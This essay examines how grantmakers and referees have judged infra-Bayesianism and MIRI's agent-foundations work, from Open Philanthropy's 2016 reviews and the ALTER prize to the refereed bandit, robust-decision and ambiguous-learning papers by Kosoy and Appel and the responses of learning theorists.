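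The two groups of reviewers answered different questions. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, wanted the outsiders to assess whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to obtain, and how much they improved the understanding of reasoning with limited computation. He did not ask them about AI risk (his email appears in Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*). The advisers judged how far the papers advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more results like these would make AI safer. Each question therefore went to people with a reasonable chance of answering it. The Long-Term Future Fund's published reasons for funding Kosoy describe no similar division.

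### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy published the outside reviews of the three finished papers, along with most of its advisers' reviews. The most favourable outside review was of a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had built a tool that let a proof-checking program reason about its own proofs. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. An adviser called the work the most impressive they knew of from MIRI, but doubted that real AI systems would ever face the problem it addressed.

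Reviewers were much less impressed by the two papers on logical uncertainty. One paper studied a learner that has to keep making predictions even though it may wait longer and longer to find out whether earlier ones were right. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. They also disagreed about novelty. One knew of no other work on unbounded delays, while the other listed nine related works and said the theorem in at least one of them already covered such delays.

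The reviewer who knew this literature also found gaps in the main proof. One step used a probability bound that holds only for a threshold fixed in advance, but MIRI's threshold depended on the random outcomes. The reviewer considered the result unproven, though probably repairable with considerable effort. The second outsider complained of "hand-waving" and questioned other passages but missed these gaps, and the adviser who reviewed the paper considered its technical quality reasonable. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" and said that Jessica Taylor, one of its authors, had posted clarifications. If Open Philanthropy had asked only the second outsider and the adviser, it might not have heard about the problem.

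Soares did not accept every criticism. The reviewer who found the gaps had asked why the paper did not use a simple standard algorithm, and Soares answered that it contained an example constructed to make that algorithm fail. Specialists can also misread unfamiliar work. An adviser who was unenthusiastic about the other logical-uncertainty paper thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the result. When asked how difficult that paper's work was, one outside reviewer left the question blank and the other said they could not judge.

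Open Philanthropy described the reviews of Kosoy's draft as "very mixed". Because the draft was unpublished, its reviews were not among those released, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers disagreed about the mathematics, its importance or the writing. Before the reviews came in, Soares gave the draft a 40% chance of a bad outside review, 35% for an indifferent one and 25% for a good one. He thought the mathematics looked impressive, but that most readers would give up on the unfinished prose.

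MIRI had warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without long discussions, whether or not the research was making progress. If so, poor reviews would be about equally likely either way and wouldn't be evidence against the research. But the praise for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper suggests that the review process could recognise good work. Soares had given that paper only a 10% chance of a good outside review, and had said he would be "quite surprised" by serious technical flaws in any of the papers. On both points, the outside reviewers told Open Philanthropy something that MIRI's leadership had not expected.

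### From sceptical reviews to a larger grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. Some of its advisers thought that versions of the research could be very valuable. They compared all the work under review to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. Its reasons for the grant included MIRI's early work in drawing attention to alignment and the chance that the reviewers were wrong. It noted that Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic.

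MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" but thought most of the criticisms reasonable. It maintained that the two papers on logical uncertainty had led directly to logical induction, a more important result on how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. The outside reviewers had not seen that result. MIRI suggested that if they had missed the papers' importance, either it had explained the papers badly or nobody could have judged their importance from the papers alone.

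A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy attributed the decision largely to one very positive review of logical induction. It did not name the reviewer, but described a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. It had not previously found anyone with similar qualifications and enthusiasm. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then made several others in the area.

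Even after an elaborate process, one specialist's opinion had a large effect on the amount. The outside reviews of 2016 were about other results, so this opinion did not overturn them. Given the balance of its advisers' opinions, Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research, but it was now more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". The specialist's review strengthened the case for funding the research as a worthwhile bet by making its small chance of success more credible.

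One enthusiastic review is also weaker evidence if the funder asked many people. Suppose a specialist has a 30% chance of being excited by good work and a 10% chance by bad work. If the funder asks one specialist, excitement is three times as likely when the work is good. If it asks ten independently, the chance that at least one is excited is 97% for good work and 65% for bad work, a ratio of only about 1.5. Open Philanthropy did not report how many researchers of this standing it had consulted. The same caution applies to any single distinguished supporter of infra-Bayesianism.

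A review on this scale would make no sense for a grant of $100,000. MIRI's senior staff alone spent so much time on it that Open Philanthropy counted their effort as one reason to give MIRI some money. But the most useful technical finding came from one reader who knew the relevant literature and checked one proof, and a small fund could afford to commission a check like that.

### Paying to make the theory easier to judge

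Funders can also pay to make difficult work easier to understand, so that more people can assess it. In June 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk paid Lukas Holter Melgaard £9,600 for a three-month project to summarise infra-Bayesianism. A good summary would have helped a grantmaker in Habryka's position, and writing one would have required someone outside Kosoy's team to read the theory closely.

It is unclear what the project produced. The fund's record of the grant gives no title for a finished summary, although its record of a later grant, $9,000 to Paul Rapoport in October 2023, gives the title of the resulting write-up, "Infra-bayesian Agents Play Population Games for Fabulous Prizes". LessWrong's index of posts on the theory lists none by Melgaard, but it shows no authors for jointly written posts, and a summary could have circulated privately. In his write-up of the April 2023 grant,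 Habryka still complained that he had found nobody who could explain the agenda fairly simply.

In March 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory, and he announced the result in May. Such explanations let more people understand what the theory claims, but readers can follow them without checking the proofs.

To attract people who could extend the theory, ALTER offered $50,000 in September 2022 for the best substantial contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda submitted before 1 October 2023. Four of the eight eligible topics concerned infra-Bayesianism directly. An entry needed either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or a new and unexpected definition with many natural properties. The announcement listed four earlier results by Kosoy and Appel as examples of the required standard.

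Kosoy, who ran the contest, was to choose three finalists. A panel would then score each from 0 to 4, for a maximum total of 16, and would award the prize only if an entry reached 12. Employees of ALTER, its board members, the judges and their close relatives could not enter. Kosoy wrote that her main reason for organising the prize was to find researchers ALTER might hire, and she promised entrants no mentoring because she wanted people who could work with little guidance.

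The contest received one submission, and the organisers decided it did not merit the prize. Other alignment prizes drew many more entries. According to LessWrong's page *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, that contest received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds and paid out between $10,000 and $20,000 in each. A later prize, for ways to make an AI system reveal what it knows, received 197 entries and paid $274,000 to 32 winners. The gap partly reflects the entry requirements, since those contests did not require a difficult theorem within one research group's framework.

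A single entry in a year suggests that very few outsiders were able and willing to do original work on the agenda. One reader of the announcement wrote that they were far from good enough to contribute. The low turnout helps explain why a funder in 2023 would have struggled to find a referee from outside Kosoy's circle. It is not evidence that the existing theorems are wrong or unimportant, since the contest did not involve evaluating them.

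The prize may still have encouraged at least one person to study the theory. On 30 September 2023, the day before the deadline, a LessWrong user called Lorxus posted "My submission to the ALTER Prize", presumably the only entry. Two months earlier, Lorxus had published a 12,000-word re-explanation of infra-Bayesianism that included the mathematics.

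## What journals and conferences have accepted

Three papers that grew out of infra-Bayesianism have passed peer review. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* accepted Kosoy's bandit paper, and the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), a leading specialist meeting, accepted one paper by Appel and Kosoy in 2025 and one by Kosoy alone in 2026. In each paper, the learner's hypotheses leave part of the world unspecified, and the main theorems prove upper limits on how much the learner can lose while it works out which hypothesis holds. The papers cover one part of the theory, and much of what Kosoy and Appel have posted on the forums falls outside that part.

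### Bandits with unknown credal sets

Kosoy illustrates the journal paper with a small city. People in one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. Each day a controller sets the length of the red and green lights at the two crossings. The expected total number of leisure trips and the expected traffic on the third road are unknown constants. The split between beach and cinema can change every day for any reason, including in response to the lights. The controller can hope to learn the constants, but not the split.

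Neither standard bandit theory covers this case. Stochastic bandits assume a fixed reward distribution for each arm, but here the changing split alters the rewards. Adversarial bandits allow rewards to change arbitrarily, but their regret bounds require either a limited number of arms or rewards that vary smoothly with the arm. Light durations form a continuum, and drivers might change their habits abruptly once a red light passes some length.

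The main theorem in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* applies to hypotheses with a linear structure. For each arm, a hypothesis lays down linear equations that the expected outcome must satisfy, and the credal set contains every distribution that satisfies them. In the city there are two such equations, one for each constant. After T rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and a term that does not grow with T, the expected regret of Kosoy's algorithm is at most

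R · Z² · W^(5/6) · √T / s.

Here Z is the dimension of the space that holds the hypotheses, W is the number of independent equations per arm, and R depends on how the hypotheses are scaled. Kosoy calls s a sine; it measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the edge of the space of possible outcomes. When the angle is small, an average outcome can nearly satisfy a hypothesis's equations and still be far from anything the hypothesis permits. The formula does not include the number of arms, so there can be infinitely many. Regret grows with √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the total regret and halves the average shortfall per round.

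The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out. It optimistically picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm many times. It then averages the outcomes and discards every hypothesis whose equations the average clearly violates. Averaging works even against an adversary, because every permitted distribution satisfies the same equations in expectation. In the city, the split may change from day to day, but the average number of leisure trips still approaches its constant.

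If the average outcome fits the optimistic hypothesis, the learner has received roughly the reward it expected and lost little; otherwise, it has learned something. Kosoy shows that each cycle of play cuts the volume of the remaining set (strictly, of its convex hull) by at least a constant factor. A convex set of very small volume must be thin in some direction, so the learner has nearly determined one combination of the unknown numbers. The same argument then applies to the remaining dimensions, at most Z times in all, so the number of costly cycles is limited.

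Requiring linear equations excludes some simple cases, such as the earlier coin, whose chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Those limits are inequalities, and with only two outcomes the theorem covers only hypotheses that fix the chance of heads exactly or leave it unrestricted. Kosoy writes that the only reason for this restriction was to make the proof much easier. She also reports that simple bandits whose hypotheses are inequalities on expected reward often had poor regret bounds, which suggests that the method of proof is not the only difficulty.

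Kosoy also acknowledges that the bound is loose. For ordinary linear bandits, a special case of her setting, it grows with Z², while other researchers have achieved bounds that grow with Z. She does not know whether the factor involving W is necessary.

Kosoy's own medical example shows how weak the guarantee is. A doctor adjusts a patient's treatment every month, and one of the three symptoms is unpredictable. Kosoy calculates that Z is 10, W is 5, s is 1 and R is at most 12, which makes the bound about 4,600 × √T after T months. If the best and worst monthly results differ by 2 units, no policy can lose more than 2T. The bound falls below that only after some five million months, even with the constants and logarithms left out. The algorithm might do far better than its worst-case bound, but the theorem is valuable because it shows that learning is possible and how its difficulty scales.

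Some of the supporting evidence, including lower bounds on regret, is in Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, also called *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz supervised. The journal paper cites these lower bounds to show that any bound of this general form must depend on both R and s. The journal's referees assessed a 75-page version that refers to the lower bounds without proving them. Kosoy revised the paper once, in April 2025, and Kevin Jamieson was the editor.

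### A general theory of robust decisions

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, an 83-page paper by Appel and Kosoy in the 2025 conference proceedings, drops the linear structure. Its models can assign any closed convex set of distributions to each action, so they can now describe the coin with a chance of heads between 0.3 and 0.6. Let f_M(a) be the lowest expected reward of action a under model M. As in the bandit paper, regret over T rounds is measured against the best guaranteed reward, T · max_a f_M(a).

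An environment can be consistent with several models at once. One true model might guarantee a reward of only 0.3 per round, while a more detailed true model guarantees 0.6. A learner with low regret against every model in its class will earn close to 0.6 or more, because it has to match the best guarantee among the true models.

Learning theorists usually prefer a more demanding benchmark, the best fixed policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid it because of a result by Tian, Wang and colleagues in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020). Tian and colleagues studied a learner that plays the same multi-step game over many episodes against an opponent whose moves it cannot see. In their hardest case, the game works like a combination lock with H binary digits. The opponent scrambles what the learner observes during the game, and only the full combination earns the high reward. The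 learner can do little except guess among 2^H combinations, about a trillion when H is 40. Against the hindsight benchmark, every algorithm's worst-case regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes until that number is comparable to 2^H. Tian and colleagues instead used the value that the learner could guarantee if it knew the game, and Appel and Kosoy use a similar benchmark.

Their theory extends the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 to measure how hard a class of decision problems is to learn. Suppose a learner estimates that two arms each give an average reward of 0.5, but under one hypothesis in its class the second arm's average is 0.9. If the learner only plays the first arm, it will never test that hypothesis, and will lose 0.4 per round if it is true. If it plays the second arm often enough, it will learn from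 the outcomes whether the estimate or the hypothesis is right. The coefficient is the smallest worst-case loss the learner can guarantee by choosing its mix of actions, counting only the hypotheses that the mix would fail to distinguish from its estimate. A small coefficient means that the learner can always either get good rewards or gain useful information.

For set-valued models, Appel and Kosoy had to change what it means for a hypothesis to be hard to tell apart from the estimate. Suppose the estimate is a fair coin and the hypothesis is that the chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.6. No amount of data from a fair coin can refute the hypothesis, so the distance from the estimate to the hypothesis should be zero. In the other direction, a coin from the range might have a 0.3 chance of heads, and enough flips would show that it isn't fair. The distance from the range to the fair coin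 should therefore be positive. An ordinary distance is the same in both directions, so they define the distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ as

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of the min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν).

The result is the distance from the hardest-to-match member of Ψ to the nearest member of Φ. The underlying D is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how easily data can separate two distributions. The result is 0 from the fair coin to the range and about 0.145 from the range to the fair coin.

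With this distance, and with M̂ as the learner's estimate, the robust coefficient at tolerance ε is, before one refinement,

min over p, max over M of [max f_M(a) − E f_M̂(a)], subject to E D²(M̂(a) → M(a)) ≤ ε²,

where p is the learner's mix of actions and E averages over actions drawn from p. The refinement softens the cut-off. A hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, but at half weight. Appel and Kosoy call the result the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. They needed it because the sharp cut-off gave no guarantee at all for hypotheses just beyond the limit.

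Their main theorem bounds regret by 2T times this coefficient plus the errors of whatever method supplies the estimates. The method they propose resembles a prediction market in which each model is a bettor that gains wealth when the market's forecasts depart from what the model permits. The market sets its forecasts so that total wealth stays constant whatever the outcome. Forecasts cannot keep departing from a true model, because that bettor would eventually own more than the total wealth. The accumulated error grows only logarithmically with the number of models. With a million models and a 5% chance of failure, it is at most about 17.5, and doubling the number of models raises that limit by about 0.7.

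Appel and Kosoy also add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the market overestimates reward. Suppose a true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm whose actual reward is 0.8, while the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the model, so that model's bettor gains nothing, and without the pessimistic bettor the learner would keep overestimating its reward. This bettor is unnecessary with ordinary probabilistic models, because a forecast close to a true model cannot be far too high.

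*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* also contains a lower bound, though a weaker one than Foster and colleagues have for ordinary models. For example, if the coefficient shrinks in proportion to √ε, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as √T (ignoring estimation error and logarithms), which over 10,000 rounds gives 1,000 and 100. According to the abstract, the bounds are not tight but fully characterise which problems are learnable at a power-law rate, meaning that regret grows as some power of T below 1. No algorithm achieves this if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. The paper's algorithm achieves it whenever the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, provided that a sufficiently accurate estimator exists, a condition the abstract omits.

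Appel and Kosoy applied the theory to two problems where others could compare the results with earlier ones. The first is the linear bandits of Kosoy's thesis, for which the bound now grows with Z instead of Z². The second is reinforcement learning.

### How much the reinforcement-learning bound improves

The second problem is a robust Markov decision process. In each of T episodes, the learner takes H steps through S possible states, with A actions available in each state. For every state and action, a model gives a set of distributions over the reward and the next state. There are too many possible models for the prediction market to handle directly, so Appel and Kosoy replace each one with a simpler model that consists of one recommended action for each state and one claim about what will follow from it. If the original model is true, so is the simpler one, and a learner that does well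 against the simpler model also does well against the original.

The new regret bound is of order H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound, by Tian and colleagues, is H²(SAT²)^(1/3) once the number of episodes reaches H³SA. The new bound grows as T^(1/2) and the earlier one as T^(2/3), so the new bound is smaller when T is large enough.

The two formulas use different reward scales. Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, while Appel and Kosoy in effect limit the guaranteed reward to 1 for a whole episode. Setting the formulas equal without adjusting for this gives a crossover at S⁷A/H⁶ episodes, or 50 with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps. On Appel and Kosoy's scale, the older bound loses a factor of H and the crossover moves to S⁷A, or 50 million episodes in the same example. The table gives both bounds on that scale, divided by the number of episodes and without constants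 or logarithms.

| Episodes | Tian and colleagues | Appel and Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| 500,000 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 50 million | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 billion | 0.022 | 0.010 |

Since the benchmark is at most 1 per episode, a bound of 1 or more is uninformative. The older bound falls below 1 first and stays smaller until 50 million episodes. The new result improves the long-run rate, which is what theorists mainly compare, but it would rarely give a better guarantee in practice for a problem of this size. The older algorithm is also computationally efficient, unlike the new one. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the square-root rate.

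Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* that the benchmarks differ too. In the games Tian and colleagues studied, both sides move at the same time. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, nature can respond to the action the learner has taken. Suppose each side shows one face of a coin and the learner wins a point if the faces match. If both sides choose at once, the learner can guarantee an average of half a point per round by choosing at random. If the opponent sees the learner's choice first, the learner can guarantee only zero. A learner that won nothing in a million rounds would therefore have a regret of 500,000 by Tian and colleagues' benchmark and no regret by Appel and Kosoy's.

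Liu and colleagues conclude that Appel and Kosoy's guarantee does not apply directly to simultaneous games, and they prove a square-root bound for those games by another method. Their algorithm is also inefficient. The older bound does not depend on how many actions the opponent has, so it should extend to an opponent that reacts if each complete plan of reactions counts as a single action. On this reading, Appel and Kosoy improved the long-run rate for their own problem but did not settle the one Tian and colleagues had posed. Appel and Kosoy's statement that the earlier framework is a special case of theirs blurs this distinction.

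### Predictions that may name several answers

In the 2026 conference paper *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy considers a learner that sees a series of cases and predicts a set of possible labels for each. The setting has no rewards or probabilities. One of her examples is a program that compresses Python files. After the characters "2=" at the start of a file, only another equals sign is legal, but after "2==" many characters are. Each hypothesis assigns a set of permitted labels to every case. A prediction succeeds if it includes the label that then appears and no label that the true hypothesis forbids.

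The learner can therefore fail by leaving out the label that appears, which it discovers at once, or by including a label that could never have appeared, which it may never discover. In ordinary online prediction, where the learner discovers every mistake, an adversary can force either only a fixed number of mistakes, however long the game lasts, or one in every round. Kosoy proved that in ambiguous prediction the number of forced mistakes can also grow roughly as the square root of the number of rounds.

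One of her examples illustrates the third case. A learner sees whole numbers and predicts their labels, which are 0 or 1. Every number can have either label, except one secret number whose label is always 1. The learner could predict "0 or 1" the first 100 times it sees a given number, then switch to predicting 1 alone if the label has been 1 every time, and switch back if a 0 ever appears. Over 10,000 rounds, it makes at most 100 mistakes on the secret number before it switches. Fewer than 100 other numbers can appear more than 100 times, and each causes at most one mistake, so the total stays below 200. A lower threshold would allow more mistakes on the other numbers, and a higher one would allow more on the secret number.

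Which case applies depends on the Littlestone dimension and the ambiguous Littlestone dimension. The first is the number of mistakes an adversary can force in ordinary online prediction. Kosoy introduced the second and defined it through trees of possible questions and answers. She proved that, for a game of any given length, it equals the best deterministic learner's worst-case number of mistakes. The number of mistakes stays bounded if both dimensions are finite. It grows with the square root of the number of rounds if only the ambiguous dimension is infinite, and in proportion to the number of rounds if both are. In the example with the secret number, the ordinary dimension is 1 and the ambiguous one is infinite.

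The best algorithm adapts a classic one by Nick Littlestone. Littlestone's algorithm can treat all surviving hypotheses alike, because the learner has made the same number of mistakes according to each of them. An ambiguous learner has to count mistakes separately for each hypothesis, because it can't tell which of its broad predictions were wrong. Kosoy also connects the problem with "apple tasting", an established problem in which a learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. She shows that every apple-tasting problem translates into an ambiguous one with the same mistake bound. This gives learning theorists with no interest in infra-Bayesianism a reason to care about the result.

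Kosoy assumes a finite set of labels and leaves a logarithmic gap between her upper and lower bounds in the square-root case. She also assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is true. All three papers assume this in some form, so they weaken realizability without removing it. A hypothesis that specifies less is easier to satisfy, but if the world violates every hypothesis in the class, the theorems don't apply. Kosoy writes that preliminary attempts to drop the assumption in the ambiguous setting suggest the classical methods fail there.

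When Kosoy announced the paper, she presented it as a first step towards a theory of how a learner could build a model piece by piece. She said she had so far had little success in deriving efficient algorithms for this from the paper, and was more optimistic about other approaches.

### Which parts of the theory the papers leave out

The refereed results support one central claim of infra-Bayesianism, that an agent can learn when its hypotheses are credal sets. They establish this for linear bandits, a broad class of repeated decisions, and reinforcement learning with a finite number of states.

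The main results do not use general infradistributions, which attach a scaling factor and a constant to each distribution. When Kosoy released her thesis, she listed extending its regret bounds to them as an open question. The conference paper does not need them because its learner chooses a complete policy before each episode and judges that policy by the reward it guarantees from the start. The learner never has to revise its beliefs partway through and reconcile them with its original plan, which is the problem infradistributions were meant to solve. The refereed work therefore still does not include the update rule that Appel and Kosoy presented in 2020 as a major part of the theory.

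The same is true of the claims about decision theory, since none of the main theorems concerns Newcomb's problem or the Nirvana trick. The 2025 framework can describe a repeated Newcomb's problem, because it lets the outcome depend on the learner's action. But this example would not test what is distinctive about the infra-Bayesian answer, since an ordinary bandit algorithm would also soon learn that taking one box pays better. None of the three papers covers infra-Bayesian physicalism, the extension to agents that reason about a physical world containing themselves.

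Even the "Bayesian" part of the name has little support in the accepted papers. In the forum version, an agent has a prior over credal sets and maximises expected reward under that mixture. In the bandit and decision papers, the guarantee has to hold for every hypothesis in the class, however unlikely the agent thinks it is. A learner that meets this standard will also do well on average under any prior, so the results are relevant to a Bayesian version, but Kosoy and Appel don't analyse one in those papers.

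Researchers outside the programme had published refereed results on closely related problems before any of these papers, including the first strong refereed evidence that agents can learn infra-Bayesian hypotheses in reinforcement learning. Shiau Hong Lim, Huan Xu and Shie Mannor presented work on learning in robust Markov decision processes at the NeurIPS conference in 2013. Appel and Kosoy describe its setting as a very narrow special case of their own. Tian and colleagues published a paper on games with several players at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021. They did not present it as a contribution to infra-Bayesianism, but Kosoy considered it the most interesting regret analysis that the theory had before her thesis.

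Kosoy had also worked on related ideas before 2020. The 2025 conference paper cites her 2017 preprint *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* as an inspiration for its prediction market, along with work on logical induction by Garrabrant and others at MIRI, which appeared at a conference on reasoning about knowledge in 2017.

### Titles that say "imprecise", "robust" and "ambiguous"

None of these papers uses "infra-Bayesian" in its title or abstract. Kosoy said she called her thesis "imprecise" instead because its regret bound holds in the worst case over all hypotheses, so in her view the work was not Bayesian in any non-trivial sense. "Imprecise" also connects the thesis to imprecise probability, whose terms it uses, including "credal set" and "lower prevision" (the lowest expected value over a credal set).

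"Robust" comes from a different literature, on Markov decision processes in which nature can choose among several transition probabilities. Appel and Kosoy define it as "multivalued" and mention imprecise probability in a footnote. Most earlier work on learning in such processes assumed that the learner trains in an accurate simulation and then moves to a slightly different real environment, whereas Appel and Kosoy have it train in the uncertain environment itself. "Ambiguous" refers to predictions that name more than one label. The three titles point to three different bodies of research, and nothing in them suggests that the papers belong to one programme.

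The reference lists don't show the connection either, because none of the three includes a LessWrong or Alignment Forum post, not even the 2020 sequence. The journal paper cites Kosoy's thesis, the 2025 conference paper cites the thesis and the 2017 preprint, and *Ambiguous Online Learning* cites the thesis and the 2025 paper. The papers are therefore self-contained, and a referee could assess them without reading hundreds of pages of forum mathematics in obsolete notation. Their acceptance also gives the posts no indirect support, because no theorem in the papers relies on a result that appears only in the posts.

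The acknowledgements in both conference papers link them to the wider programme. They list MIRI, the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, the Effective Ventures Foundation USA and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder. Donors who backed Kosoy and Appel without being able to judge the mathematics therefore helped pay for some results that specialists later accepted.

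### What acceptance establishes

An editor or programme committee accepts a theory paper when it believes that the results are correct, new and of interest to the field, though acceptance doesn't show how closely referees checked the proofs. Three acceptances in two venues are good evidence that Kosoy and Appel can produce research that meets the ordinary standards of learning theory, which funders in 2020 had to take on trust. The acceptances also make it somewhat more likely that the unrefereed posts are careful work, but the fact that a theorem about bandits passed review doesn't show that a different theorem about infradistributions is true.

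Acceptance is weaker evidence for a paper's claims about its place in the literature. According to the 2025 abstract, the paper improves on the state of the art in both applications. The claim about reinforcement learning holds only in the long run and for an opponent that can react, but reviewers accepted the paper without either qualification in the abstract. Specialists can work this out, but a funder who reads only the abstract could easily think the improvement is larger and more general than it is.

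The referees also did not need to decide whether the work helps AI alignment. Like the journal paper, the two conference papers use examples from outside that field, including household robots, investment portfolios and a messaging app that suggests emojis.

The theorems don't address several problems that matter for alignment. In the 2025 paper, the learner already knows how to calculate its reward from what it does and observes, but a large part of the alignment problem is specifying what an AI system should pursue. In the reinforcement-learning result, the learner starts afresh in every episode, so it can recover from any mistake, whereas some errors by a powerful system could be permanent. The algorithms are also allowed unlimited computing time, which is awkward for infra-Bayesianism in particular because Kosoy's case for incomplete hypotheses began from the fact that a real agent has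 less computing power than the world it is trying to predict.

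## How learning theorists and imprecise-probability researchers have responded

Specialists can also judge published work by using it, correcting it or comparing it with what was already known in their field. Learning theorists have begun to do this with Appel and Kosoy's 2025 conference paper. Researchers in imprecise probability have published almost nothing about infra-Bayesianism, although its basic objects come from their field. In 2026 a group outside CORAL built and tested infra-Bayesian agents.

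### Learning theorists

Kosoy is a doctoral student in learning theorist Shay Moran's group at the Technion. Moran and three co-authors developed a theory of "partial concept classes", in which a hypothesis may answer "don't know" for some cases. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, call this the most notable earlier work on hypotheses that describe only part of an environment. On 7 January 2026 Kosoy presented her work on ambiguous online learning at a Technion seminar organised by Chaim Even Zohar. Specialists evidently take her seriously as a researcher, but neither her place in Moran's group nor the talk is an outside assessment of the theory, because doctoral students routinely have a supervisor's support and speak at their own university.

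Citations by outsiders are better evidence, though their weight depends largely on how the citing paper uses the work. The most substantive is in Liu and colleagues' 2026 paper on Markov games, which are games that move between states as the players act. Liu and colleagues point out that Appel and Kosoy's guarantee does not apply directly to simultaneous moves. This point required a close reading of the theorem, and it limits the theorem's scope without disputing its proof.

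Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, include the same conference paper in their reference list but do not discuss it in the body of their article. The citation therefore shows little more than awareness. Yet the two projects overlap considerably. Ito and colleagues study a learner that repeatedly plays an unknown zero-sum game, and they measure how far its average reward falls short of

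v* = max over x of the min over y of u(x, y),

where u(x, y) is the learner's expected reward when it plays x and the opponent plays y. This is the most that a player can guarantee with a fixed action. They present the resulting measure, "pure-strategy maximin regret", as a new one. But suppose each of the learner's actions is an arm, and the arm's credal set contains every outcome distribution that the opponent could bring about. Then v* is exactly the benchmark in Kosoy's bandit paper.

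Ito and colleagues chose this benchmark because it allows much better bounds. Against an arbitrary opponent, regret relative to the best fixed action in hindsight must in general grow as √T, where T is the number of rounds. They prove that regret relative to v* grows only as log T in many games. Between 10,000 and a million rounds, √T increases tenfold and log T increases by half. In one game with the log T bound, the learner's first action gives a reward of 0 or 0.1, depending on the opponent, and its second gives −1 or 1. The first action guarantees at least 0, so v* is 0, and a learner that settles on it has no further regret relative to v*, even if the second action would have given 1 in every round.

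Kosoy had found a similar result two years earlier. The thesis version of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* contains a logarithmic bound for repeated zero-sum games in which the learner sees the opponent's moves, provided the best strategy beats the others by a clear margin. Ito and colleagues also study this setting, but the body of their paper compares their results only with other learning theorists' work. Learning theorists seem to care about some of the questions infra-Bayesianism raises, and they can apparently arrive at those questions without it.

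The most direct continuation of the journal paper is by Kosoy herself and Vinayak Pathak, also of CORAL, so it does not show uptake by outside researchers. It does address a weakness an outsider might have raised, that the earlier algorithms came with no bound on computing time. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order √T for bandits whose arms and outcomes each fill a ball and whose hypotheses are linear equations. They and their AI tools had first reached regret of order T^(2/3), and they credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the improvement.

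Slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for them unless a widely believed conjecture is false. One of them replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of possibilities. The hardness of this version is a serious restriction, because a simplex is the natural choice when the learner observes one of a few distinct outcomes, such as which symptoms a patient has this month.

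### What learning theory already knew

Several groups had studied hypotheses or opponents of this kind under other names. Kosoy and Pathak point to a framework by Pour and colleagues in which each hypothesis permits a set of labels and the learner has to guess one of them. Kosoy and Pathak also show that "smoothed" adversaries are a special case of the adversaries in their own framework. A smoothed adversary may choose any distribution that is not too concentrated, for example one that gives no number from 1 to 10 a probability above 0.2. All such distributions form a credal set. In the smoothed setting the learner knows this set in advance, but an infra-Bayesian learner has to discover which set applies.

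The closest precedents for infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning are robust Markov decision processes and Markov games. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed how to plan for the worst case when each action has a set of possible transition probabilities that is known to the planner. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* notes that a robust Markov decision process is equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game in which one player chooses the action and the other chooses a distribution from the permitted set. Results about learning in games are therefore relevant to infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, as long as the order of moves matches.

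The benchmark, the value a learner could guarantee, also came from this literature. Tian and colleagues trace its use to 2002 work by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz. The learner Tian and colleagues study never sees its opponent's moves, so the same action in the same state may lead to different results for reasons it cannot observe. It therefore cannot work out the rules of the game even from unlimited data, but it can still approach the guaranteed value.

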